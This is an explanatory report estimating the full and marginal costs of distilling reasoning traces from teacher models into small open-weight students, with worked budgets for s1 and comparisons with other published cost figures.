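# What it costs to distil reasoning traces into a small open model

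## What a distillation budget has to cover

Distillation means training one language model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually more capable, and it may be a commercial system that outsiders can reach only through a paid interface (an API). The student here is a smaller open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its published parameters and train it further.

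Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of training. One matches the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which requires access to the teacher's internals. The other uses text the teacher has written, which requires only its answers. DeepSeek used the second method when it fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on the output of its reasoning model R1. Frontier labs now also have the student write while the teacher grades each token, but someone who buys answers from a closed model gets only the text. The costs below are therefore for training on text.

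A reasoning trace consists of the intermediate steps a reasoning model writes before it answers, together with the answer. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) prints a very short one, in which a model counts the r's in "raspberry". The model goes through the word letter by letter, keeping a running count, and wrongly arrives at 2. The researchers force a second attempt by inserting the word "Wait" where the model was about to stop. The model then spells the word out, finds three r's and gives 3 as its final answer. The answer is one digit, but the steps take roughly a hundred words even abridged for print, and a buyer of traces pays for all of them.

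Providers count that text in tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* splits the phrase "tiktoken is great!" into six. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb of 100 tokens to 75 words for ordinary English, which puts the raspberry trace at about 130 tokens. OpenAI charges for API use by the token, and it notes that a reasoning model's output tokens can include internal steps that never appear in the answer.

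Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the step that turns traces into a changed student. It means further training of an existing model to predict the tokens of given example answers. *Compress-Distill* (2026), a study of shortened traces, lays out each example in the usual way: the question, then the reasoning steps between two markers, then the answer. The student reads the question and predicts what follows one token at a time, and after each batch of examples the training program adjusts the parameters so that the teacher's actual tokens become more probable. For a question x and a teacher output of k tokens, y₁ to yₖ, training lowers the quantity

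loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)]

where p is the probability that the student gives to each token, given everything before it. The question itself adds nothing to the loss. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) masks it for that reason, so that the student learns to reproduce the trace and not the prompt. Since the sum runs over every token of the trace, a long trace costs more twice over, first when the teacher writes it and again on each epoch (full pass over the dataset) of training.

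### The pipeline

The s1 project shows the whole sequence on a small scale. Muennighoff and colleagues first collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources. More than half came from one collection of mathematics problems, and about two hundred came from two small sets the team made itself. They then sent each question to Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model and stored the trace and answer it returned.

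A distillation budget may have to cover more than one request per question. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) settled on sixteen answers to each question in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, the paper behind the OpenThoughts datasets. This produces more training examples from a limited stock of questions, but it takes sixteen requests per question.

The next step is filtering. Removing failed requests cut the s1 pool to 54,116 examples, and removing examples with formatting faults cut it to 51,581. Two Qwen models then attempted every question, a third model graded the attempts, and the researchers dropped every question that either Qwen model could already solve, which left 24,496. They then selected a final set of 1,000 spread over 50 subject areas. The yield, y, is the ratio of kept traces to paid requests. Here it was about 1.7%, or some 59 requests for every trace used in training.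 The yield was low by choice, because the team wanted the smallest dataset that would work. Guha and colleagues tried a range of filters on the teacher's answers, found that none clearly beat keeping everything, and dropped the step. They instead filtered the questions before the teacher answered them.

Fine-tuning the student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on the thousand traces took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The researchers then tested the model on three sets of problems that they had checked for overlap with the training data.

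After evaluation, a team usually changes something and trains again. *Compress-Distill* reports 48 runs in its main comparison alone. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments, varying one step of the recipe at a time and usually training a student on 31,600 examples. They call such exploration "prohibitively expensive" for many researchers, citing the cost of teacher inference (running the teacher to get its answers) and model training.

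### The ledger

Those steps, and the people who carry them out, give the budget its items:

**total = questions + trace generation + curation + (number of runs × cost per run) + evaluation + labour**

*Questions* covers finding, buying or writing the problems, which costs little where public collections exist but may cost a good deal where only specialists can write them. *Trace generation* covers the teacher's tokens, or the processors that run an open-weight teacher, including requests whose answers are later discarded. *Curation* covers removing duplicates, grading answers and selecting what to keep, often with other paid models. The *number of runs* includes every time the student is trained, even if the result is never used. The *cost per run* is the number of GPU-hours one run takes, multiplied by the current rental price per GPU-hour. A GPU-hour is one processor used for one hour.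 *Evaluation* covers the computing needed for each candidate student to answer the test problems, plus building a test where the domain has none. *Labour* is the time people spend on all of this.

These costs grow at different rates. Keeping N traces takes N/y teacher requests, where y is the fraction of requests that yield a trace worth keeping, so a low yield raises the cost of generating traces but not the cost of training. The cost of each training run grows with N and the length of the traces. The number of runs depends mostly on how much the team knows at the start, and labour probably depends more on the number of runs than on N.

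The cost of repeating a training run to find a good learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) is easy to overlook. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models, describes fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model at four learning rates, using 256 GPUs for 36 hours each time. Each run took 9,216 GPU-hours, or about $18,400 at the report's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. The four runs cost about $73,700 in total and led to one checkpoint for the next stage. Evaluation, merging and confirmation took about 12 more hours. The dataset was far larger than anything in s1, so these dollar amounts do not apply to a small project, but a small project that does not know its learning rate has the same reason to train several times.

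### Marginal cost and full cost

Correct cost estimates for the same student can differ widely because they may cover either the marginal cost or the full cost. The marginal cost is what it costs to repeat a known recipe when the models, data and code already exist. The full cost is everything spent to reach the result, including discarded data, failed runs, evaluation and labour.

Muennighoff and colleagues released their data and code, so someone who repeats their training pays nothing for questions, traces or curation and needs only one run. That run takes about seven GPU-hours, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) prices at "a few tens of dollars". This is a fair price for the run, but it excludes the 59,029 requests to Gemini and the comparison runs the team used to test its selection of questions.

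Larger projects publish marginal figures too. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a training cost of $5.576 million (2.788 million GPU-hours at $2 each) and states that this excludes earlier research and comparison experiments. Few papers quantify what they exclude. *DeepLoop* (2026), a study of a model architecture, is an exception. It lists about 3,700 GPU-hours for its main reported experiments and about 7,000 more for exploratory work left out of the main paper, so the reported experiments used about a third of the total.

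The gap is wider at company scale. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of research computing spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. These companies build models from scratch and pursue many lines of research at once, so these percentages do not justify budgeting ten times the cost of the final run for a distillation project. Denain and Wu also note that a competitor who learns what works could repeat a result for a fraction of the original cost. If so, final runs should take a larger share of computing at companies behind the frontier. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not clearly fit it. With three companies and wide error bars, Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

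A newcomer's spending will fall somewhere between the two costs, depending on what others have already published for the domain. In competition mathematics, they have published nearly everything: problems with known answers, traces, training code and tests. In a field without such material, the newcomer can still borrow general lessons about training, but has to pay for questions, grading and tests, and probably for more failed attempts.

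Neither cost includes pretraining the student or creating the teacher, which are both large expenses. The *Olmo 3* developers estimate that training their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Roughly 47 of those days went on building the base model before any reasoning training. Even this total is close to the marginal cost of training one more model, since they had already developed the recipe on smaller ones. The s1 student has about the same number of parameters, and Muennighoff and colleagues could start from it without paying to build it. Someone else had also paid to create the teacher, so a customer pays only for its tokens.

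### Who could afford it, and what the money buys

A developer that has published a model's weights cannot take them back, and others can train the model to do things it could not do on release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, therefore argue that an assessment should look at the capability a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning. They sort the possible actors into four tiers:

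- ordinary users, who leave the weights alone
- skilled developers, who have a single machine and public fine-tuning tools
- professional teams, who can carry out full fine-tuning
- well-resourced actors, whose money, data and computing compare with a developer's own

The tier definitions contain no prices, so we need the ledger's total to judge which tiers can afford the work. The second tier can probably afford to add one domain's capability to a released model if it costs a few thousand dollars, but perhaps only the fourth can if it costs millions. Tse and colleagues add that the tiers interact, because a professional team can modify a model and release the result for ordinary users to download. One actor with the money may therefore be enough to provide the capability to users who pay none of the development cost.

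Developers already make budget assumptions of this kind. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied what a determined adversary could do with it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an adversary who has technical expertise, can collect data in the domain and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on GPU-hours, but could not build a model of that level from scratch. In this report's terms, this adversary takes the student as given. The seven-figure sum is the adversary's assumed budget, not an estimate of what the work would cost.

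Spending the money would not guarantee the capability either. Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts instead of showing it examples. They briefly tried SFT and added tooling in the cybersecurity domain and found them "minimally effective". The trial was short, and gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning before release, which may have left little for imitation to add. The result is still some evidence, because the team were specialists with ample computing.

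Results are better in mathematics. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 8 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition before the s1 training and 15 after it, without the "Wait" device. The student's gain depends on the pairing of teacher and student as well as the budget. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), students with under a billion parameters were trained to write summaries. Those with a reasoning teacher gained 18.7 points over the untrained model, while those with a non-reasoning teacher of the same size gained 0.6, which is indistinguishable from zero.

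*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites earlier findings that students can fail to learn from overly complex data and that the teacher's ability limits the student's. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) likewise warns that a detailed derivation may be in a form the student struggles to learn. Choosing a teacher with higher test scores does not necessarily help. Guha and colleagues got higher average scores from students of QwQ-32B than from students of DeepSeek-R1, although R1 beat QwQ-32B by 8 points on one of their science tests and by 23 on the other.

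## The published low-cost figures and what they count

The best-known price for a distilled reasoning model is that of s1, which researchers from Stanford, the University of Washington and two other institutions published at the end of January 2025. Within days, Gizmodo's *New AI Reasoning Model Rivaling OpenAI Trained on Less Than $50* put the cost at less than $50 in cloud computing credits. SiliconANGLE's *New LLM developed for under $50 outperforms OpenAI’s o1-preview* (2025) also gave the $50 figure, but added that Niklas Muennighoff, one of the two researchers who started the project, had told TechCrunch the hardware cost about $20. TWIML AI's *Inside s1* (2025), a podcast interview with him a month later, still had the $50 figure in its title.

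In their headlines, Gizmodo wrote that the team "trained" the model for under $50, while SiliconANGLE wrote "developed". Fifty dollars is a plausible marginal cost of training the model but far too low for the full cost of developing it.

### The hourly price behind $20 and $50

Sixteen H100 GPUs running for 26 minutes use 6.9 GPU-hours. That costs $20 at a rental price of about $2.90 per GPU-hour, and less than $50 at any price below about $7.20.

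Both prices are realistic. Sacra's *NeoClouds Win on Reserved GPU Pricing* lists H100s at $6.16 an hour from the cloud company CoreWeave (about $43 for the s1 run), $3.93 from Amazon (about $27) and $3.44 to $3.67 from Lambda, a smaller provider (about $24 to $25). Lambda has also advertised reserved H100s from $2.29 an hour, or $16 for the run. Customers who bid for a few days or weeks of spare capacity could pay even less. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* found such offers at $1 to $2 an hour in August 2024, or $7 to $14 for the run.

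Muennighoff's $20 probably reflects an ordinary rental price of the time. Sky-T1, another project from January 2025, trained on eight H100s for 19 hours at Lambda's rates. AINews reports the cost as under $450, or no more than $2.96 per GPU-hour. At that rate, the s1 run would cost $20.50.

The $20 is what the computing time would cost to rent, which may not be what anyone paid. Muennighoff and colleagues did part of their work on Marlowe, a GPU cluster at Stanford, with financial support from the university. The rental price is still the right one for a newcomer to use, because the alternative is to own the machines. Latent Space puts the cost of setting up and maintaining an H100 in a data centre at $50,000 or more, so the sixteen used in this run would cost at least $800,000.

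### What the teacher's traces would cost

Gemini answered all 59,029 questions before the team discarded any of them for being too easy. Its reasoning averaged about 700 tokens per question for crossword puzzles and about 4,700 for past problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The average over the whole pool was 3,600 tokens, for a total of about 212 million.

The price of those tokens depends heavily on the teacher. Hugging Face's *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI* compares two models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many providers' models. It estimates $14 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and $0.41 for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, whose weights are open. Both companies have since released newer models, so we should treat these prices as reference points. They give the following bills for the s1 pool:

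- at $14 per million tokens, about $2,980, or roughly 145 times the $20 training run
- at $0.41 per million tokens, about $87, or roughly four times the training run

Even with the cheap teacher, generating the traces costs more than the widely reported training run. The actual bill could differ from both figures. The token count covers only the reasoning, so the questions and final answers would add to the cost. About 4,900 requests ended in errors, and a provider might not charge for those. Another teacher would produce longer or shorter traces than Gemini did, and some providers would not show the buyer the full reasoning.

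The thousand traces that the team kept contain 4.7 million tokens, about 2% of the total. They would cost $66 or $2 on their own at the same two prices. Nearly all of the cost of the traces is therefore for ones that the team left out of the training set.

### Grading and sorting

The two Qwen models used to screen out easy questions, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, together made about 103,000 attempts, two for each of the 51,581 questions left at that stage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, then compared each attempt with a reference solution. The grading prompt tells Claude to write an explanation before the final "Yes" or "No", so every verdict includes some extra text that must be paid for. Claude also assigned questions to subject areas, which adds at least another 24,496 calls if it handled one question at a time.

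The cost of a call depends on how long the question, the attempt and the solution are. At an assumed one cent per call, the roughly 128,000 calls cost about $1,280. That assumption could be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction, and the bill would still be far above $20. Running the two Qwen models costs extra.

This cost does not include making sure that the training answers were right. Muennighoff and colleagues accepted errors because they wanted the student model to learn the process of reasoning. When they later graded the final thousand answers with Claude 3.7, it judged only 53.6% correct. A buyer who insisted on correct answers would need more requests for each trace kept.

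### Whether the discarded traces were necessary

Muennighoff and colleagues might have avoided buying 59,000 traces by picking 1,000 questions at the start and sending only those to Gemini. They tested this alternative by training the same student on other selections of 1,000 traces and comparing the results.

One selection was random, another spread the questions evenly over subject areas and ignored difficulty, and a third took the thousand longest traces. The team also trained a student on the full pool. The results were clearest on AIME24, the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. The student trained on the chosen thousand solved 15, the one trained on the random thousand solved 11, and the one trained on questions selected only for subject diversity solved 8, the same as the model before any training. The student trained on the full pool solved 16.

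The paper's introduction gives the average loss from the simpler selections as "around -30%", which is easy to misread as 30 percentage points. The random selection scored 13 points below the chosen thousand, and the diverse selection scored 23 points below. Relative to the chosen thousand's score of 50%, these are drops of 27% and 47%, so the figure makes more sense as a relative loss.

The evidence that careful selection helps is moderate. On AIME24, where one problem is worth 3.3 points, the 95% confidence intervals are wide. They run from 10 to 40 points below the chosen thousand for the diverse selection, and from 37 points below to no difference for the longest traces. The gaps are much smaller on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, where the random selection scored 90.6% and the chosen thousand 93.0%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the longest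 traces did slightly better than the chosen thousand, at 59.6% against 57.6%. Muennighoff and colleagues report that scores can change noticeably when they repeat a test with identical settings, because small numerical differences build up over a long trace.

If selection helped, the discarded traces are part of the cost, because the selection method used them. After the easy questions were removed, the program picked a subject area at random and ranked its questions by the length of Gemini's reasoning, which required traces even for the questions it passed over. It then drew one question from the ranking, where each question was half as likely to be drawn as the one ranked above it.

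The team bought more traces than the method required. It could have removed the easy questions before buying any, because that step used only the questions, the reference solutions and the Qwen models' attempts. Gemini would then have needed to answer about 24,500 questions instead of 59,029. At the average trace length, this cuts the higher bill from about $2,980 to $1,230 and the lower one from $87 to $36. The real saving would be smaller, since the remaining harder questions tend to have longer traces. Even after filtering first, the team would have paid for about 24 traces for every one it used.

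Selection also explains why training cost so little. Training on the full pool took 394 H100-hours, against 7 for the 1,000 selected examples, and the two student models' AIME24 scores do not clearly differ. At $2.96 per GPU-hour, the full run costs about $1,170. The $20 run was possible because the team had already collected and sorted a much larger dataset.

### The s1 bill with these items included

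The comparison runs should also be counted. The run on the full pool took 394 GPU-hours. If each of the three alternative selections took about as long as the final run, the four comparison runs used 415 GPU-hours in total, or 60 times the headline figure.

The team also compared limits on how much of each example the student sees in training. A limit of 4,096 tokens cut off 74% of the examples, often before the final answer. The resulting student solved 30% of AIME24 and wrote 20,721 tokens of reasoning per problem. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, which cut off nothing, the student solved 50% and wrote 6,984 tokens per problem. A bad setting therefore costs money in testing as well as in training, because the student writes more per problem.

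Testing is a substantial expense at this scale. One pass over the three test sets covers 728 problems and, at the better student's average response lengths, takes about 2.5 million tokens, more than half the size of the training set. Google's API kept returning an error when the team tried to test Gemini, so they typed all 30 AIME24 problems into Gemini's web page by hand.

| Item | Quantity | Assumed price | Cost |
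|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 7 GPU-hours | $2.96 per GPU-hour | $20 |
| Teacher's reasoning | 212 million tokens | $0.41 to $14 per million | $87 to $2,980 |
| Grading and sorting | 128,000 calls | 1 cent per call | $1,280 |
| Four comparison runs | 415 GPU-hours | $2.96 per GPU-hour | $1,230 |
| **Total** | | | **about $2,600 to $5,500** |

This total is more than a hundred times the cost of the $20 run, but it is still below the full cost because it leaves out the Qwen attempts, the testing, the comparison of training lengths and the labour of ten authors. A month of an experienced engineer's time would probably cost more than everything in the table.

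The cost of the student also shouldn't include everything in the paper. Much of the team's work went into making a finished model think for longer or shorter. In one experiment, they resampled answers until one came in under a length limit, which took an average of 655 tries per problem at the tightest limit. Someone who only wants a capable student doesn't need to repeat that work.

### What other headline figures count

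The earliest widely quoted figure of this kind was more complete than the one for s1. Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) describes training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to follow instructions, with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the teacher. The researchers spent less than $500 generating 52,000 instructions and answers, or under one cent per example. Training took three hours on eight A100 GPUs and cost less than $100. The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem* added the two costs and reported a total under $600. Most of that total went on generating the examples, even though they were ordinary answers without long reasoning. Counting only the training run, as the s1 headlines did, would have given a figure under $100.

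Sky-T1 is closer to s1. NovaSky, a group at Berkeley, fine-tuned the same Qwen student on 17,000 examples distilled from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model. The $450 covers only the 152 GPU-hours of the final run. It excludes earlier attempts and the cost of generating the traces, including the incorrect ones that the group threw away. AINews reports that students with 7 and 14 billion parameters improved little and often produced repetitive text. Adding programming problems at first made the student worse at mathematics, until the group added harder problems. NovaSky could only have learned these things by training other students. *Sky-T1* (2025) thanks the companies Lambda and Anyscale for computing support, so the $450 may also be a rental equivalent.

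Sometimes outsiders cannot reconstruct a figure. The developers of Light-R1, another 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, gave a cost of $1,000 and described their hardware as "12 x H800 machines". In a question titled *12 x H800 machines* on the model's public discussion page, Armaan11 asked how they had arrived at that cost. Twelve GPUs for six hours at $3 per GPU-hour would cost only $216. If "machines" means servers with eight GPUs each, the total would be $1,728. The servers would cost $1,000 at about $1.74 per GPU-hour, but a reader has to guess both the hardware and the price.

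The figures for DeepSeek's models cover a different kind of work, and the press has mixed them up. Fanatical Futurist's *Researchers trained an OpenAI rival in half an hour for $50* (2025) puts the training cost of R1 at $5.6 million, while Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts it at $300,000. The larger figure is the published training cost of DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 from, and the smaller one can only cover the further training that turned V3 into R1. Together they come to about $5.9 million, excluding the earlier research that DeepSeek left out of the V3 figure.

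R1's further training relied mainly on reinforcement learning. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying examples from other companies' models. If the denial is accurate, we can learn little about distillation from R1's price, except what it can cost to create a teacher from an existing strong base model.

| Model | Headline figure | Kind of training | What the figure counts | What it leaves out |
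|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (2023) | under $600 | Distillation | Teacher's answers and one run | Evaluation, labour, the student's pretraining |
| Sky-T1 (2025) | under $450 | Distillation | One run of 152 GPU-hours | Traces, earlier students, evaluation, labour |
| s1 (2025) | $20 to $50 | Distillation | One run of 7 GPU-hours | Traces, grading, comparison runs, evaluation, labour |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | about $300,000 | Mainly reinforcement learning | Further training of an existing model | DeepSeek-V3 |
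| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | $5.576 million | Mainly pretraining | 2.788 million GPU-hours at $2 | Earlier research and comparison experiments |

Some companies give a ratio instead of a dollar figure. Sternlicht (2025), in *China’s MiniMax debuts M1 AI model that it says costs 200x less*, reports MiniMax's claim that its M1 model cost 200 times less to train than GPT-4. A ratio is harder to use because the reader has to know that both costs cover the same stages of training. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took under a quarter of MiniMax's research computing, which suggests that the company spent several times more on research than the price of a run would indicate.

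### Do the low figures mislead?

Defenders of the low figures can point out that many people only want to repeat a result. NovaSky, like the s1 team, published its data and model, and the $450 in its title is a fair description of what a reader would pay to "train" the model with that data. A newcomer may not need to depend on a closed teacher. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes that R1's licence allows people to train new models on its outputs.

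The best evidence for this view is s1's successor, s1.1. A week after releasing s1, the team sent the same thousand questions to DeepSeek-R1 and trained the student again in the same way, using the new traces. On the 2025 AIME, s1.1 scored 50.0% and s1 scored 26.7%, both without the "Wait" device. Since the team already had the questions, this improvement took a thousand traces and one training run. At the original trace length, the traces would cost $66 even at $14 per million tokens, so the traces and training together would cost less than $100. Longer traces would raise that, but probably not beyond a few hundred dollars.

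AI developers have a commercial reason to worry about this marginal cost. The Decoder quotes the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued after Alpaca's release that broad access to a model, even through a paid API, lets competitors nearly clone it without the work that went into the original fine-tuning dataset. On this view, the developer's past spending offers little protection, and including it in a cost figure would overstate what a competitor has to pay.

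Critics reply that such prices are a poor guide to what it takes to get a result for the first time. Gizmodo wrote that s1 "piggybacked" on the training of Gemini, and that nobody should expect to train even a small model from scratch for $50. The student's pretraining matters too. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Qwen's trillions of tokens of pretraining text already contained a great deal of reasoning, and that a thousand examples merely activated an ability the model had. Their comparison of datasets does not test this hypothesis. If it is right, the same thousand-trace recipe may achieve much less in a field that the student's pretraining barely covered.

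Finding a good teacher model can also take failed attempts. After releasing s1.1, the team tried Claude 3.7 as a teacher, got worse results than with R1 and did not publish the scores. A newcomer can skip that trial by copying s1.1, but one who works in another field has to find out which teacher suits the student model.

I think the low figures are accurate as the cost of repeating the work, but misleading when a headline presents them as the cost of developing a model. The fault lies mostly with the headlines, since Stanford CRFM listed its two expenses separately, DeepSeek stated what its V3 figure excluded, and Muennighoff and colleagues described their run in minutes and GPUs. In a domain where nobody has published suitable questions and traces, the itemised s1 bill is a better starting point than the $20 figure.

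## What it costs to generate reasoning traces

The sum behind the s1 trace bill works for any dataset. Keeping N traces at a yield of y takes N/y requests, and the provider charges for the tokens the teacher reads (input) and the tokens it writes (output):

**cost = (N / y) × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)**

When the teacher answers a single question, nearly all the money goes on output. The question might take 300 tokens, and the reasoning and answer 4,000, including any reasoning that the provider does not show. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), a study of how to spend a limited teacher budget, reports that major providers typically charge four to five times as much per token for output as for input. At four times, output makes up 98% of the bill in this example.

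Batch and caching discounts can lower the cost of generating traces. A batch discount applies to the whole bill in exchange for slower responses, which suits trace generation because nobody is waiting for the replies. A caching discount applies only to input that the provider has recently processed. It saves almost nothing on single questions, but it can halve the bill when the teacher works through many steps with tools.

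### Paying for rejected traces

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* tracks both what the buyer spends on the teacher in total and how many of the teacher's tokens end up in the training set, because buyers also pay for the answers they reject. Filtering before the request lowers both, but filtering afterwards lowers only the number of training tokens, since the buyer has already paid.

The study measured the difference on agents, which are models that work through a task in several turns and use tools such as a search engine. The researchers first trained a student on complete demonstrations by the teacher. They then let the student attempt the tasks, and had the teacher take over at a random point and finish the job. They compared keeping every continuation with two ways of filtering:

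- On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require evidence from several Wikipedia passages, keeping only the successful continuations removed 32.5% of the training tokens and saved nothing on the teacher.
- Asking the teacher to continue only where the student had failed, and then keeping the successes, cut the teacher's cost by 30.4% and the training tokens by 56.7%.

On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the second method cut the teacher's cost by 41.5%. The method may slightly reduce the student's accuracy. The HotpotQA student scored 0.48 points lower than one trained on every continuation, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.83 points. The ALFWorld student scored 1.40 points lower, but the confidence interval for that difference includes zero.

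The same principle applies to ordinary questions and answers. For example, s1 could have removed the easy questions before sending any to Gemini.

Many projects retry questions the teacher gets wrong, which makes the yield easy to misread. Suppose the teacher answers a question correctly with probability q, and a project allows up to K independent attempts. The chance of getting a correct trace is 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ, and the expected number of requests is that chance divided by q. The yield per request is therefore q regardless of K, so retrying a question does not raise the expected cost of a correct trace for it.

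Across a whole dataset, the yield per request falls as more attempts are allowed, because the later attempts go mostly to the harder questions. If the teacher gets half the questions right 95% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, one attempt at each question produces a trace for 72.5% of questions and 72.5% of requests. With a second attempt at the questions it missed, 87% of questions produce a trace, but only 69% of requests do. The yield per request is the figure to use in the formula. Papers often give the yield per question instead, which makes the traces look cheaper than they were.

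### The price of 10,000 traces

A buyer can compare teachers by pricing the same job, 10,000 kept traces. If each request has 300 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens, and the buyer keeps 80% of the answers, the job takes 12,500 requests, with 3.75 million input tokens and 50 million output tokens in total. The 4,000 output tokens make each trace about as long as the average one in s1.

The prices for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale are those used for the s1 bill. The output price of a third model, the open-weight teacher Qwen3-235B, can be estimated from a published bill. In *PACT*, a study of tool-using agents, Du, Luo and colleagues (2026) calculate that the model cost $44.59 for 62.1 million input tokens and 8.97 million output tokens at OpenRouter's prices. If an output token cost four times as much as an input token and no caching discount applied, the output price was about $1.82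 per million tokens, or about $2.08 if it cost five times as much.

None of these models is among the newest on sale in October 2026, and providers change their prices often, so the table also includes a high and a low assumed price for closed models. It sets the input price at a quarter of the output price throughout.

| Teacher | Output price per million tokens | 10,000 kept traces | One kept trace |
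|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, assumed high price | $30 | $1,530 | 15 cents |
| GPT-5.2 (closed) | $14 | $713 | 7 cents |
| Closed model, assumed low price | $3 | $153 | 1.5 cents |
| Qwen3-235B (open weights) | $1.82 | $93 | 0.9 cents |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale (open weights) | $0.41 | $21 | 0.2 cents |

With any other teacher, this dataset would cost about $51 for each dollar charged per million output tokens. A 50% batch discount would cut the GPT-5.2 cost to $357.

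Traces from GPT-5.2 cost 34 times as much as traces from DeepSeek, but discarding most of the traces can raise the bill even more. If the buyer kept only 1.7% of them, as in s1, 10,000 kept traces would cost about $33,600 from GPT-5.2 and about $980 from DeepSeek. A buyer that selective could therefore spend more with DeepSeek than someone who kept nearly all of GPT-5.2's traces.

### When the teacher uses tools

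Input stops being negligible once the teacher works in several turns. At each turn it reads everything that has happened so far, writes its next step and gets a reply from a tool. If the instructions take a tokens and each turn adds b more, then T turns require the teacher to read

T × a + b × T(T − 1)/2

tokens in total. With 2,000 tokens of instructions, 1,000 tokens per turn and ten turns, the teacher reads 65,000 tokens, although the whole record is only 12,000 tokens long. Doubling the number of turns to 20 raises the input to 230,000.

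Most of this is text that the provider has already processed, and caching gives a discount on it. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* splits the input accordingly:

**cost = input price × (input tokens − cached tokens) + cache price × cached tokens + output price × output tokens**

The study puts the price of cached input tokens at around a tenth of the ordinary input price. In the ten-turn example, each request after the first repeats all of the previous request's input, so 54,000 of the 65,000 input tokens could come from the cache. This would cut the input cost by about 75%, to the price of 16,400 ordinary input tokens. Actual savings depend on how often the provider still has the earlier text stored, and the study's dollar figures are based on estimated rates.

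Du and colleagues report the costs of this kind of work in unusual detail. Their tasks take a chain of look-ups. One asks the model to identify a nature reserve from a clue about a tribe's dance, then divide its area by the birth year of the scientist who discovered oxygen. The researchers generated traces with a large teacher and a small one. Each teacher called one tool after another until it gave an answer or ran out of turns, and the researchers kept the trace only if they could verify the answer. They used GPT-5.4 to divide the reasoning into labelled stages.

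| | Qwen3-235B as teacher | Qwen3-8B as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens for the traces | 62.1 million | 44.2 million |
| Output tokens for the traces | 8.97 million | 5.72 million |
| Cost of the traces | $44.59 | $7.77 |
| Cost of dividing them into stages | $55.09 | $31.60 |
| Total | $99.68 | $39.37 |
| Traces accepted | 73.0% | 55.4% |

The large teacher processed about seven input tokens for every output token it generated. At the prices inferred above, input made up 63% of its bill, and cutting the input charge by three quarters would have reduced that bill from $44.59 to about $23.

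The final training set held 2,099 traces, including some from another model, xLAM-32B, which filled gaps and whose cost is not included in the bill. The large teacher's tool-use traces therefore cost somewhat more than 2.1 cents each, more than twice as much as the single-question trace from the same teacher in the earlier example.

Dividing the traces into stages with GPT-5.4, a closed model, cost more than generating them with Qwen3-235B, the open teacher, although it used less than a fifth as many tokens. GPT-5.4 cost about $4.12 per million tokens, counting input and output together, and Qwen3-235B about 63 cents. Plain SFT doesn't require dividing the traces, which is for a training method that gradually stops imitating the teacher's reasoning.

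The small teacher was cheaper despite its lower acceptance rate. If both teachers attempted the same questions, an accepted trace from Qwen3-8B cost between a fifth and a quarter as much as one from Qwen3-235B. Du and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter student on traces for 1,096 questions that both teachers had solved. After plain SFT, it scored 24.66 on their main test with the small teacher's traces and 26.15 with the large teacher's. The student scored 28.60 before training, so SFT alone made it worse with either teacher's traces, though other settings might have worked better. Their own method, which combines the traces with reinforcement learning, raised the score to 28.65 with the small teacher's traces and 31.76 with the large teacher's.

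### Datasets that take several requests per trace

The basic formula assumes one kind of request per trace, but many synthetic datasets need a sequence of different kinds, and each step can fail. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2026) describes such a process for conversations in which an assistant uses tools. The teacher model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, has no real tools to call.

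The teacher first writes a series of tool calls, then a user request that those calls would satisfy. It then works out the calls again from the user request alone, and the program discards the example if the essential calls don't reappear. Next, the teacher makes up each tool's reply and writes a summary for the user. A single exchange with two tool calls takes about six requests to the teacher, and a model then checks the finished conversation. Some examples need extra requests to add realistic errors.

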